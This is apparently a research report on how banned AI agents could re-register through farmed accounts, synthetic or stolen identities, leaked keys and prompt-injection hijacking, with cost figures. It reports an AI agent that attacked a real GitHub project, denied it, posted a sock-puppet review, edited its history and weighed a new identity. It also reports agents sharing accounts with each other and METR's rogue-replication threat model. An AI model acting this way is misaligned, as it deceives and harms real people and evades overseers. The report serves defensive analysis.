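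In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the internet and found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It created an account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and submitted malicious code to the project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces AISI's account of what followed. An outside user warned publicly that the submission contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second GitHub account to post a supposedly independent review that found nothing wrong. Its reasoning shows that it delayed the review by a few minutes so the two accounts would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for its verification. The agent also wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names.

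AISI reports that when people challenged the agent's code submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) says that none of the out-of-bounds Mythos 5 runs solved the exercise, and cites human vigilance, the platforms' own defences and exhausted computing budgets as reasons.

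The second account made this an ordinary Sybil attack. The fresh identity would have been whitewashing, but AISI says only that the agent considered it. A public accusation prompted the idea, not a revocation. An agent may therefore prepare its next identity when people lose trust in its current one, so a service that looks for returning agents only after closing an account could look too late.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its security alert, so nobody learned whether the agent would have gone through with a new identity. The alert came from general monitoring, which detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

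Agents in this test also did something that resembles what happened at OpenAI. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and included instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found these accounts and used them. This differs from re-registration, in which one agent uses several accounts, because here several agents shared the same one. GitHub would have seen only continued activity on an old account, so checking only new registrations would not have detected the reuse.

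### What the replays found

In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published studies that recreated the Mythos 5 run in simulation to find out whether the original behaviour was a fluke and whether the model had understood that its targets were real.

Anthropic restarted the run from a point in the original transcript where the model had already failed at its first attempts and was close to attacking. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Because of that starting point, the 83% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general. The original figure of 9 runs in 43 is a better guide to that, although those runs took place with the safeguards off.

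AISI's researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether attacking would cause harm. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

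The model often justified itself by concluding, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. If it were simply confused, it should also have mistaken some simulated people for real ones. AISI found no invalid arguments that simulated people were real, so the mistakes consistently favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies. AISI had also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than its predecessors.

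These experiments measured whether a model would go ahead with an attack, not what it would do after losing an account. But they suggest that a suspension notice might not work. Mythos 5 discounted clear statements about reality when they stood in the way of its task, so it could also treat a notice from a real service as part of the exercise. The model's answers about harm also did not predict its actions, so an agent's assurance that it won't come back may not be reliable.

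### Campaigns that people direct

When a person runs the agents, that person decides whether they return, and the model's inclinations matter much less. A September threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes cyber campaigns against multiple victims by a state espionage operator, several people seeking money, and a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys to AI services. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case.

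Of these, the hacker with stolen keys is the most relevant to re-registration. Closing the victim's account doesn't affect any account in the hacker's own name, and the hacker could regain access with a second stolen key without registering. The pattern was the same at Hugging Face, where agents used real users' logins while their own attempts to register apparently failed. The hacker's case isn't a documented return, because using a stolen key doesn't show that anyone had previously banned the hacker.

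### How the record compares with METR's forecast

In 2024, METR described a more extreme possibility in a threat model it called rogue replication. AI agents would operate outside human control, earn money, and use it to buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. They would have to keep obtaining computing and payment accounts, and no principal would be responsible for them.

By May 2026 METR was assessing a more modest danger, which it called a rogue deployment: agents running without the knowledge or permission of the company that owns them. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded in its risk report that agents could start limited rogue deployments but could not withstand a thorough investigation. But Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* quotes METR as expecting the robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months".

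The OpenAI incident began within weeks of that assessment and is consistent with both parts of it. The first alert, in June, did not stop the unauthorised activity. The activity resumed within days of the July revocation and ran for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop it. The agents had executed commands on other companies' machines, but their models ran on OpenAI's computers, so they could not continue once OpenAI had investigated fully and ended the runs.

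That dependence is the main difference from the 2024 forecast. Neither OpenAI's agents nor AISI's had to pay for their own computing, and staff started each new run. An agent that rented its own computers would lose its ability to run, not just its access to one service, if its hosting account closed and it could not open another. It would have a much stronger reason to register again than any agent in the July incidents, and no company could end the attempt by stopping a test.

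## What does a farmed account or a synthetic identity cost?

An AI agent that depended on its own accounts would have to pay for each new one, and the price depends largely on what the service checks. Many services check only that an applicant controls an email address, a phone number or a normal web browser. Account farms, which create and sell accounts in bulk, can often pass these checks for a few cents. Other services, such as banks, also ask for an identity document and a photo of the applicant's face. Passing those checks without using a real person's identity requires inventing a person, and the price of that is much harder to establish.

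### How account farms divide the work

Farms buy many of their inputs from specialists. Some hold phone numbers and sell the verification codes that platforms send to those numbers. Others sell email accounts, internet connections or solutions to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. The farm combines these into working accounts, which it sells directly or through dealers. The larger suppliers take bulk orders and run customer support.

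For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues monitored 27 sellers of Twitter accounts for ten months. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts, typically for 4 cents each. An email account to register with cost about half a cent, according to *Fake users reap real gains*, a Royal Canadian Mounted Police article about the study. Sellers charged 20% more for a Twitter account with a confirmed email address.

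CAPTCHAs blocked 92% of the sellers' attempts to register, but each attempt cost so little that the sellers still created millions of accounts. The block rate alone would have made the CAPTCHAs look effective.

The 27 sellers together earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year. In a typical period they registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later caught sending spam, and at their peak 60% of those it suspended for abuse. A banned agent doesn't need to solve the puzzle or own a phone if it can pay a business that does, so a check won't keep the agent out if any such business can pass it easily.

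### What a phone check costs to pass

To verify an applicant's phone number, a platform texts it a code that the applicant must enter to register. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks what suppliers charge to get a fake account through this step. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the index in December 2025 with an analysis of a year of its data.

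The researchers found 17 suppliers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time according to the university, or five according to COTSI's *Methodology*. A script collects the price and available stock for each combination of platform and country. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to those with more stock, so a low price with little stock behind it has little effect. In July 2024 the index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions. The platforms include social media, cloud providers, online banks and AI companies, so the index covers many of the services an agent would want.

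| Where or what | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Shopify, worldwide | $0.08 |

The country figures cover the year to July 2025. They differ mainly because SIM cards cost more in some countries than in others. Platforms reject many of the cheap virtual numbers that companies rent in bulk, so reliable verification requires an ordinary SIM card. In Japan and Australia, these cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification.

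A supplier can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. University of Cambridge researcher Anton Dek explains that suppliers recover the cost of the card by selling its use on popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. Requiring a phone number for each new account therefore protects a smaller service, such as the code host in the earlier example, less than it may assume, because the farm has already covered the cost of the number elsewhere.

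Prices also vary by platform. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, the study's senior author, suggested that stricter vetting might explain WhatsApp's higher price. WhatsApp told the newspaper that it also uses technical and behavioural signals to screen users, so passing the phone check doesn't guarantee a lasting account.

A phone number's country matters most when other users can see the number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, which both tie accounts to visible numbers. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another country's election without most readers noticing. If a service accepts numbers from everywhere, an attacker can therefore register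 at the cheapest country's price, whatever SIM cards cost where the service is based.

### From a verified number to an established account

The buyer pays the listed price for a verification, which may not produce a usable account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one big supplier and over 90% with another. Platforms may still remove accounts that pass verification. In a 2024 test, the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, found that X removed half of the fake accounts reported to it, which the centre considered good progress.

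Established accounts cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale, with a combined asking price of over $64 million. The median asking price was $298 for an Instagram account and $755 for a TikTok account, thousands of times the price of a phone verification for the same platforms. Sellers had created about 30% of the accounts before 2020. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts that the researchers identified as fraudulent.

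Buyers pay much of that premium for followers, which an agent wouldn't need just to use a service. But they pay some of it for age and an apparently normal past, which help an account avoid detection. The market suggests that social media platforms do make old names more valuable than new ones, and in Friedman and Resnick's model this gap deters cheats. But relying on the gap has a weakness, because the model assumes that an offender has to earn a good standing, and here the offender can buy one.

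### What happened when platforms tightened their checks

A stricter phone check can raise the price of farmed accounts. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) reports a ten-month study in which the team bought 4,695 Google accounts and examined 300,000 more. The market price fell by 30–40% during the study because farms had found free internet phone numbers that satisfied the check. After Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to verifying one account each, the price returned to its earlier level.

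*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a set of slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues on the same study, puts prices at $85 to $500 per 1,000 accounts. Only the cheaper accounts, below about $150 per 1,000, had fallen in price, so the new rules added at most about 6 cents to the cost of an account. That could matter to someone who needs 100,000 accounts, but hardly at all to someone replacing one.

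Account farms also adapted by switching phone services. One service had supplied the phone numbers for 80% of the accounts the team bought earlier, but only 12% of the 2,478 it bought after the change. Numbers from services the researchers had not seen before made up part of the difference.

Google could not block every phone company that farms used without shutting out many honest users. Ten companies accounted for half of the abusive accounts, but at most of them, almost all customers were honest. The slides give figures for eight companies. At seven of them, between 91% and 99% of the Google accounts were good. Blocking a company where 98% are good would shut out 49 honest users for every abuser. At the eighth, an internet phone service, only 41% were good, so blocking it would mostly affect abusers.

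Twitter tried a mass ban instead. The researchers built a detector that could identify 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered. About 6 in every 100,000 accounts it flagged were flagged wrongly. Twitter used it to disable several million accounts at once. Immediately afterwards, the researchers tried to buy 14,067 more accounts, and only 10% worked. Two weeks later, 46% of another 6,879 worked, because the ban had emptied the sellers' stock without changing how they registered new accounts. The RCMP article concludes that a platform needs to run such a detector at registration and also make registering more expensive.

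### Police raids and the regulation of SIM cards

Platforms can make phone numbers harder to use, and governments can act against the SIM cards behind them. A SIM farm is a set of devices that holds anywhere from a handful to tens of thousands of cards. In October 2025, police from several European countries raided a network that operated from Latvia. They seized about 1,200 devices, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. The network had helped create more than 49 million accounts, or over 1,200 for every card seized, although it had presumably used other cards before.

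Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and more than 3,000 victims, with losses of over €4.5 million in Austria alone. Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* reports that police in Lithuania arrested two suspects the same month and found nearly 200 devices and about 75,000 SIM cards. That is nearly twice as many cards as the Latvian farm held, which suggests that neither farm was exceptional.

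Britain has since banned SIM farms themselves, and the ban had taken effect by early November 2026. *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (Home Office, 2026), published in July, gives guidance on the new offences and on legitimate uses of the devices. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) describes the devices as able to use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn. A mobile operator had helped police find suspected farms by sharing signs of them on its network, and the operation led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. Nick Sharp of the National Crime Agency, quoted in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026), expects the possession and supply offences to help the agency's work.

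Before the ban, possessing the equipment was not itself an offence, so police had to connect a farm with fraud. Possession alone can now be an offence, unless the owner has a legitimate use for the equipment. The ban should make British numbers riskier to supply and therefore more expensive. COTSI could show whether the price of a UK verification rises from the 10 cents it cost before the law came into force.

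Other countries require buyers to identify themselves. Latvia's parliament voted on 29 October 2026 to make prepaid SIM users register from September 2027. According to UA.News' *Latvia to introduce registration for prepaid SIM cards*, Latvian police have found unregistered cards in about 30% of the fraud cases they investigate. Even a perfectly enforced law would not affect the other 70%, and some offenders in the 30% would switch to foreign or falsely registered cards.

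India checks the identity of SIM buyers but still has a black market in SIM cards. In May 2026, police in Hyderabad announced the arrest of 66 people across 13 states and the seizure of 544 cards, 432 of them still sealed. The Siasat Daily's *66 held, 544 SIM cards seized as Hyderabad Police crack down* reports that 20 of those arrested sold SIM cards for phone companies. Some of the cards were registered to real customers who knew nothing about them. Registration probably raises the price, since somebody has to be deceived or paid for each card. It also means that a farm's misuse of a number can harm the person whose name is on the card.

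National rules also shift the trade to other countries' numbers. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, suppliers stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A platform can respond by accepting only numbers from countries with expensive SIM cards, but this would exclude most of the world's honest users.

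### A worked case

By the earlier rule, returning is profitable if the agent's earnings before the next revocation (*gt*) exceed the cost of a new credential (*c*). Suppose the agent again earns its operator $20 an hour, and the code host requires a US phone number. At the average price of 26 cents, the agent earns back the cost of the new account in 47 seconds.

Failed attempts raise the cost of a working account to about $1.24 if the operator pays for every attempt and only 21% succeed, as with the worse supplier in the Cambridge test. The agent would earn that back in just under four minutes, and the $4.93 price of a Japanese number in about 15. To make the return unprofitable, the code host would have to recognise the agent and cut it off before it recovers the cost. Since access tokens commonly last an hour, even an immediate revocation might leave the agent time to earn $20.

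If an agent lasts two hours and earns $40, its operator would lose money only if the price of a US verification rose more than 150-fold. No SIM regulation has raised the price by nearly that much, and a verification in Japan costs only 19 times as much as one in the US.

Phone checks do work against abuse that earns little per account. If a spam account earns one cent an hour, it has to survive for 26 hours to pay for a US number and about three weeks to pay for a Japanese one, so a service that removes spam accounts within a day can make spamming unprofitable. Phone checks are a poor defence against an agent doing skilled work, because its access is worth far more than a spammer's.

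### Checks of documents and faces

A synthetic identity is an invented person or company. In 2021, the US Federal Reserve defined synthetic identity fraud as using a combination of personal information to fabricate a person or entity in order to commit a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. The information can be partly genuine, such as a real identity number attached to an invented name. The definition includes entities, so it also covers an invented company that claims to be an agent's principal.

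A synthetic identity may keep its credentials for longer than a stolen one, because an invented person cannot notice an unfamiliar account and complain, as a theft victim might. This raises *t* and makes a higher price worth paying.

Remote identity checks usually use software to judge whether a photographed document is genuine, compare the face on it with a picture of the applicant, and look for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. Each of these tests can let an impostor through (a false acceptance) or turn an honest applicant away (a false rejection). Adjusting a test to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

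In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 programs for detecting fake faces, submitted by 45 developers. The tests covered nine types of deception, from a photograph held up to the camera to a realistic mask. Some programs detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. The programs used only ordinary camera images. NIST tested them before today's video generators existed, so the results don't give an error rate for current AI-made faces, but they do show that a good score against one type of fake is little assurance against another.

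Remote identity checks can also reject many honest applicants. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One of the better products, whose errors did not differ significantly between demographic groups, wrongly rejected about 10.5% of applicants, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

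Under NIST's 2025 identity guidelines, which US government services follow, automated document checks should accept no more than 10% of false documents and reject no more than 10% of genuine ones. Suppose a service with exactly these error rates receives 100,000 applications, 100 of them with false documents. It would admit 10 applicants with false documents and reject 9,990 honest ones. Nearly all the people who complain about a rejection would be telling the truth, so the service needs another way to verify them that also resists impostors.

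A 10% acceptance rate also means that an applicant with a false document needs ten attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. For the agent whose access is worth $40, returning is profitable only if an attempt costs less than $4. Real attempts aren't independent, because software that rejects a forgery once will probably reject it again. The service can also limit retries or compare new applications with rejected ones, which can make a mediocre test much more expensive to beat.

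Generative AI affects this calculation mainly by making attempts cheaper. If a forged document costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $200 and our agent's operator loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $1, each success costs $10 and the operator makes a profit, even though the software is as accurate as before. These prices are invented, because COTSI tracks only phone verifications, but the trend is real. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, warned banks about identity documents that criminals had altered or created with AI. Banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023.

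Services can avoid judging pictures of documents by reading the chip in a modern passport. The chip contains data that the issuing government has digitally signed, and the service can verify the signature. Someone who invents a person cannot produce that signature without the government's secret key, so they would have to trick the government into issuing a genuine passport or use a real person's. But many honest people have no such passport, and a service that wants them as customers will keep accepting photographs.

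### How much an agent can do without human help

An operator can handle these purchases and checks for an agent. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, partly tests whether an agent could manage alone. It covers the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining money and computing power, taking a copy of its own weights, installing the copy on another machine and keeping it running there. The researchers ran the 86 tasks in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies and cloud providers, where they could.

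In the first round, five leading models could rent cloud machines but had trouble with financial companies' identity checks. In results from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found the five best models strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. A banned agent whose program is still running can skip the stages where the models did worst, because it needs a new account rather than a new copy of itself.

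The institute concludes from such tests that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, and that a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The first conclusion is weaker for re-registration, because account farms sell some of the components. A model that fails a laboratory task because it can't receive a text message could, outside the laboratory, pay someone 26 cents to receive it.

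Models have also improved a great deal since 2025. In the British test of July 2026, Mythos 5 opened GitHub accounts by itself, but that same month Hugging Face rejected some of OpenAI's agents as bots. Agents could therefore already pass some sites' registration checks unaided. Neither site normally asks new users for an identity document, so these results don't show how today's agents would do against a document check.

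Money may be the greater obstacle for an agent with no operator. Even a ten-cent verification requires a way to pay, and banks and card companies usually check documents before opening an account or issuing a card. If the agent's bank cancels its card in time, the agent may be unable to buy even a cheap identity, because it lacks the more expensive identity it would need to pass the document check for a new card. Cancelling the card won't stop the agent if it has money elsewhere or if a person is willing to pay on its behalf.

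## What if the new credential belongs to a real person or company?

Phone, document and face checks all look for something false, such as a forged passport or a computer-generated face. A banned agent can get past them by using the identity of a real person or company. The government's signature on the passport chip is then genuine, and the company is in the official register, so a more accurate check doesn't help.

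A revoked agent or its operator can return under a real person's or company's credential by using a key that someone else has exposed, giving orders to an agent that a legitimate principal still runs, or using a straw principal. A straw principal is a real person or company whose verified identity is used for another party's agent. That identity may be lent, sold, stolen or given up under pressure.

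### Keys that leak and keep working

Developers often write keys into a program's code for convenience, and anyone who can read the code can copy them. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, measured how often this happens on public websites. They searched a September 2025 archive of about 10 million sites, including the scripts that each page loads, for text that looked like keys to 14 services. They then sent harmless requests to the services to see which keys worked. About 2 million pieces of text looked like keys, but only 1,748 worked, including 181 for OpenAI and others for cloud companies and payment firms.

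GitGuardian, a security company, detected 23.8 million secrets in code that people published on GitHub in 2024, but *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that detecting a secret doesn't show that it still worked. The figure of 1,748 is a minimum, because Demir and colleagues found text resembling 557 types of credential but tested only those for the 14 services.

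The working keys had been publicly visible for an average of 12 months, and at least one for five years. The study would have missed most keys that owners revoked within days, so the average describes the keys an intruder could find, not every leaked key. In the model of repeated return, a key like this takes almost nothing to obtain and can last for months, so nearly any gain makes it worth using. OpenAI's agents used exposed keys in this way at Hugging Face.

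The owner of a stolen key can revoke it, but many owners don't, even after a warning. Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations, then tested the keys daily for two weeks. The number of keys visible on the websites halved, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. Deleting a key from a web page doesn't disable it, so anyone who copied it earlier can still use it.

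The researchers suggest that some owners thought deletion was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and couldn't easily replace it. Owners can also misjudge what a key allows. One developer, whose software runs in drones and toys from many manufacturers, first told the researchers that an exposed key gave only read access to public code. It actually gave full control, including over the software that manufacturers receive.

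The 119 working GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 3,496 of them through a single key. Thirteen keys gave administrative control of entire organisations. An intruder with that much control may be able to create more credentials, which would keep working after the owner revoked the original key.

AI agents also leak credentials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined 17,022 agent skills in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Skills are add-ons that give an agent instructions and code for a particular job. The researchers found 520 that exposed credentials, 83 of them deliberately malicious. Most of the accidental leaks came from debugging messages, which agent software passes to the model along with everything else a program prints. Developers removed keys from 107 original skills, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

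### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

A banned actor doesn't need its own credential if it can direct an agent that already has one. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a bug report. The agent may follow them because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

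Hijacking someone else's agent isn't strictly re-registration, because the banned actor gets no credential of its own. But the actor can operate again, using the permissions that a legitimate principal gave the agent. To reach an agent that can change a company's software, it may need only an account that can post a comment, and such an account can cost a few cents.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attempt. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker would need 200 attempts on average if each had the same chance of success, and a program could easily send that many automatically.

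Real attacks still seem to be rare. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub bug reports, code submissions and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes on to agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, though the search would have missed instructions in plain view. More than half targeted a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running tests. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, so an agent could still read them months after they appeared.

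Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 items to five current models with simulated tools. Four models never followed the hidden instructions. The fifth, the smallest and fastest, followed them in eight cases, four of which were attempts to steal secrets such as keys. A project that uses an agent to read every new report has reason to choose a small, fast model like this one. The experiment recorded only each model's first response, so it doesn't show how a longer attack would have gone. Two of the resistant models often returned no answer, which stopped the attack but left the agent's real job undone.

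The victim may not notice a successful hijack, because users often see only the agent's final message, which may not mention what else the agent did. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies calls a manipulated agent a "confused deputy". TechInformed reports that the agencies warn audit logs may look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. CyberScoop reports that some companies admit they may never solve prompt injection.

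### People who lend their identities

The best evidence on straw principals comes from human workers. Sanctions bar North Korea from the US market, so it places IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. The employers believe they have vetted the person doing the work.

The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three American men who let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The workers used these identities to pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The fingerprints presumably came from the men themselves, in which case a more accurate scanner would have made no difference. The employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went abroad. One of the men, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least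 $4,500 and $3,450.

Other schemes used stolen identities on a larger scale. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports 68 stolen identities and 311 defrauded businesses. In a case based in New Jersey, remote IT workers used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. A Ukrainian man was sentenced to 60 months in prison after selling stolen American identities to workers who got jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

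Companies can serve as straw principals too. The organisers in New Jersey set up companies with bank accounts but no employees or business, so that the workers would appear to be affiliated with legitimate firms. In another case, a New York man used his own company to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false or stolen identities. Checking that the companies existed would not have exposed either arrangement.

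These cases show that a well-funded organisation can get through strict checks hundreds of times and keep its access for years. We can't tell from them how often vetting fails, because they leave out the workers whom employers rejected and the schemes that nobody has discovered. An organiser needs only a few people willing to lend their identities, though most may be as reluctant as Friedman and Resnick expected. The FBI says that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, verify identities or lend their accounts, and that they look for people under financial stress (Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026).

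Vetting makes a return more expensive. Even the smallest payment in the three lenders' case, $3,450, is about 13,000 times the 26-cent price of a US phone verification, although it also bought continuing help. An agent earning $20 an hour would need about a week of non-stop work to recover it. If one person could register 50 agents, together they would recover it in about three and a half hours. China's system lets one verified person register any number of agents. He, Shan and colleagues, who describe the system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), expect a market in verified identities to develop there. People could also sell credentials that prove only that the holder is human.

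Lenders also risk prosecution. The man who received at least $3,450 had to forfeit $681,926, and the soldier went to prison for a year. These penalties should deter people who expect to be caught. But someone who needs money this month may give little weight to a prosecution that could take years, and lenders in other countries may never be prosecuted.

An AI agent might need less from a straw principal than these workers did. An employer expects to see its employee on video and send them a laptop, while a service that registers an agent expects a program to do the work, probably on a rented computer. The real operator therefore has less to hide once the principal has passed the check.

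### To revoke or to wait

When a service suspects misuse of a real identity, it has to decide whether to revoke the credential before it knows who is responsible. Revoking it may cut off an innocent person or company and every agent that shares the credential, but waiting lets the intruder continue.

Suppose the small shop from the earlier example now has ten agents on one key, each earning it $20 an hour. Replacing the key everywhere would take 24 hours, so revoking it would cost the shop $4,800. The service thinks it's equally likely that an intruder has the key or that the alarm is false. It needs four hours to find out which, and an intruder would do $100 of damage an hour.

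If the service revokes the credential at once, the cost is $4,800 whether or not the alarm is real. If it waits, a false alarm costs nothing, and a real intruder costs $5,200, which is the same $4,800 plus $400 in damage. Even if there is a 50% chance that an intruder is at work, waiting is cheaper, at an average of $2,600.

If each agent has its own key, revoking the suspect one costs only $480, while waiting costs $440 on average, so the choice is nearly even. If the shop can also replace that key within an hour, revoking costs $20 and waiting costs $210, so the service should revoke immediately. Fast replacement can therefore make a service more willing to cut off a guilty customer, because it could quickly restore the customer if it turned out to be innocent.

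These invented numbers leave out who bears each loss. The shop loses business when its agents stop, while the intruder's victims may be strangers who have no say in the decision. Waiting also makes little sense if the agent could do severe damage in a single call, for example if it has access to a bank's systems.

The person named on the credential may not know that it exists. In a Nashville case, conspirators stole the identity of a man named Andrew M., and most or all of the wages that a North Korean worker earned using it appeared under the real man's name in tax and social security records. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that the employers paid more than $250,000. A service that banned this identity would shut out a man who had never used the service. If services allowed one identity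 per person for life, he would have no other to use, so a strict limit makes a fair appeal more important. In China's system, the registry can cut off all of a person's agents at once, but He and colleagues say that the rules for appeals remain unsettled.

### Limiting the damage

If each agent has its own credential, an issuer can stop one agent without stopping the rest. The agencies' guidance recommends a verified identity for every agent. But separate credentials help little if an intruder has taken over the account that issues them, because the intruder can create another. A straw principal can also register another agent after the issuer revokes the first.

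Short lifetimes work well against keys left unnoticed on websites. If the keys that Demir and colleagues found had expired after an hour, almost all of them would have been useless by the time anyone looked. But an intruder who steals a refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. Expiry doesn't stop a hijacked agent either, because its principal keeps renewing its credentials.

An issuer can also tie a credential to one device. The device holds a secret key in a chip that is designed never to release it, and signs each request with that key. Someone who copies the credential to another computer cannot produce the signature. Otsuka and colleagues argue that without some kind of hardware binding, nobody can enforce a rule that only one copy of an agent may use an identity. They also note that credentials for a running program can prove which program is making a request but not what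 it will do next, so a hijacked agent on the right device would still pass.

In the North Korean cases, checking that a request came from the company's own laptop also would not have exposed the workers. Employers sent laptops to the addresses of the people they thought they had hired, and helpers there gave the workers remote access, so the requests did come from those laptops. In September 2026, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected sites of this kind in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices.

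Companies can shorten the time a stolen key remains useful by notifying each other quickly. Demir and colleagues report that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to publicly exposed keys by disabling them automatically, notifying the owners, or both. Automatic disabling works even if the owner never reads a warning, whereas 58% of the researchers' own emails bounced. But it can break an innocent customer's service without warning. It also requires a visible leak, and there is none when an agent is hijacked or someone willingly lends a credential.

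The agencies also recommend having a human approve an agent's most consequential actions. This could stop a hijacked agent from making a large payment if the principal reads the request carefully, but it offers no protection when the principal is a straw who approves whatever the real operator wants. Meeting the principal in person has a similar weakness. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments contributed to, recommends in-person interviews but warns that the workers already send stand-ins to meet people.

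### Whom an investigator can find

Tracing a credential leads to the principal named on it, who may not be the one responsible. If a key was leaked, the named principal is its careless owner, and if an agent was hijacked, it is the company that runs the agent. For a straw principal, He and colleagues distinguish a definite legal person from a responsible one. The identity system can work as designed and still lead to the wrong person, and finding the right one then takes an ordinary investigation.

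Tracing is still useful when a real person or company lends its identity, because investigators can search the lender's address and the lender may have records of who paid. In the New Jersey case, investigators recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, and two American organisers received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months. Eight other defendants were still at large in April 2026.

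## Can a service recognise a banned agent under a new name?

A service that bans an agent usually keeps some record of the closed account and can check new accounts for similarities to it. This can work even when the new credential belongs to a real person and passes every document check, because the service compares what the accounts do and use rather than the names on them.

### What can link two accounts

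Suppose the code host bans the shop's agent, and a week later an account under another name starts uploading the same website and paying with the same card. The card could match because a freelance web designer pays for several clients, and the website could match because the shop has hired someone new. An innocent explanation is less likely when both match.

| What matches | What it suggests | An innocent explanation |
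|---|---|---|
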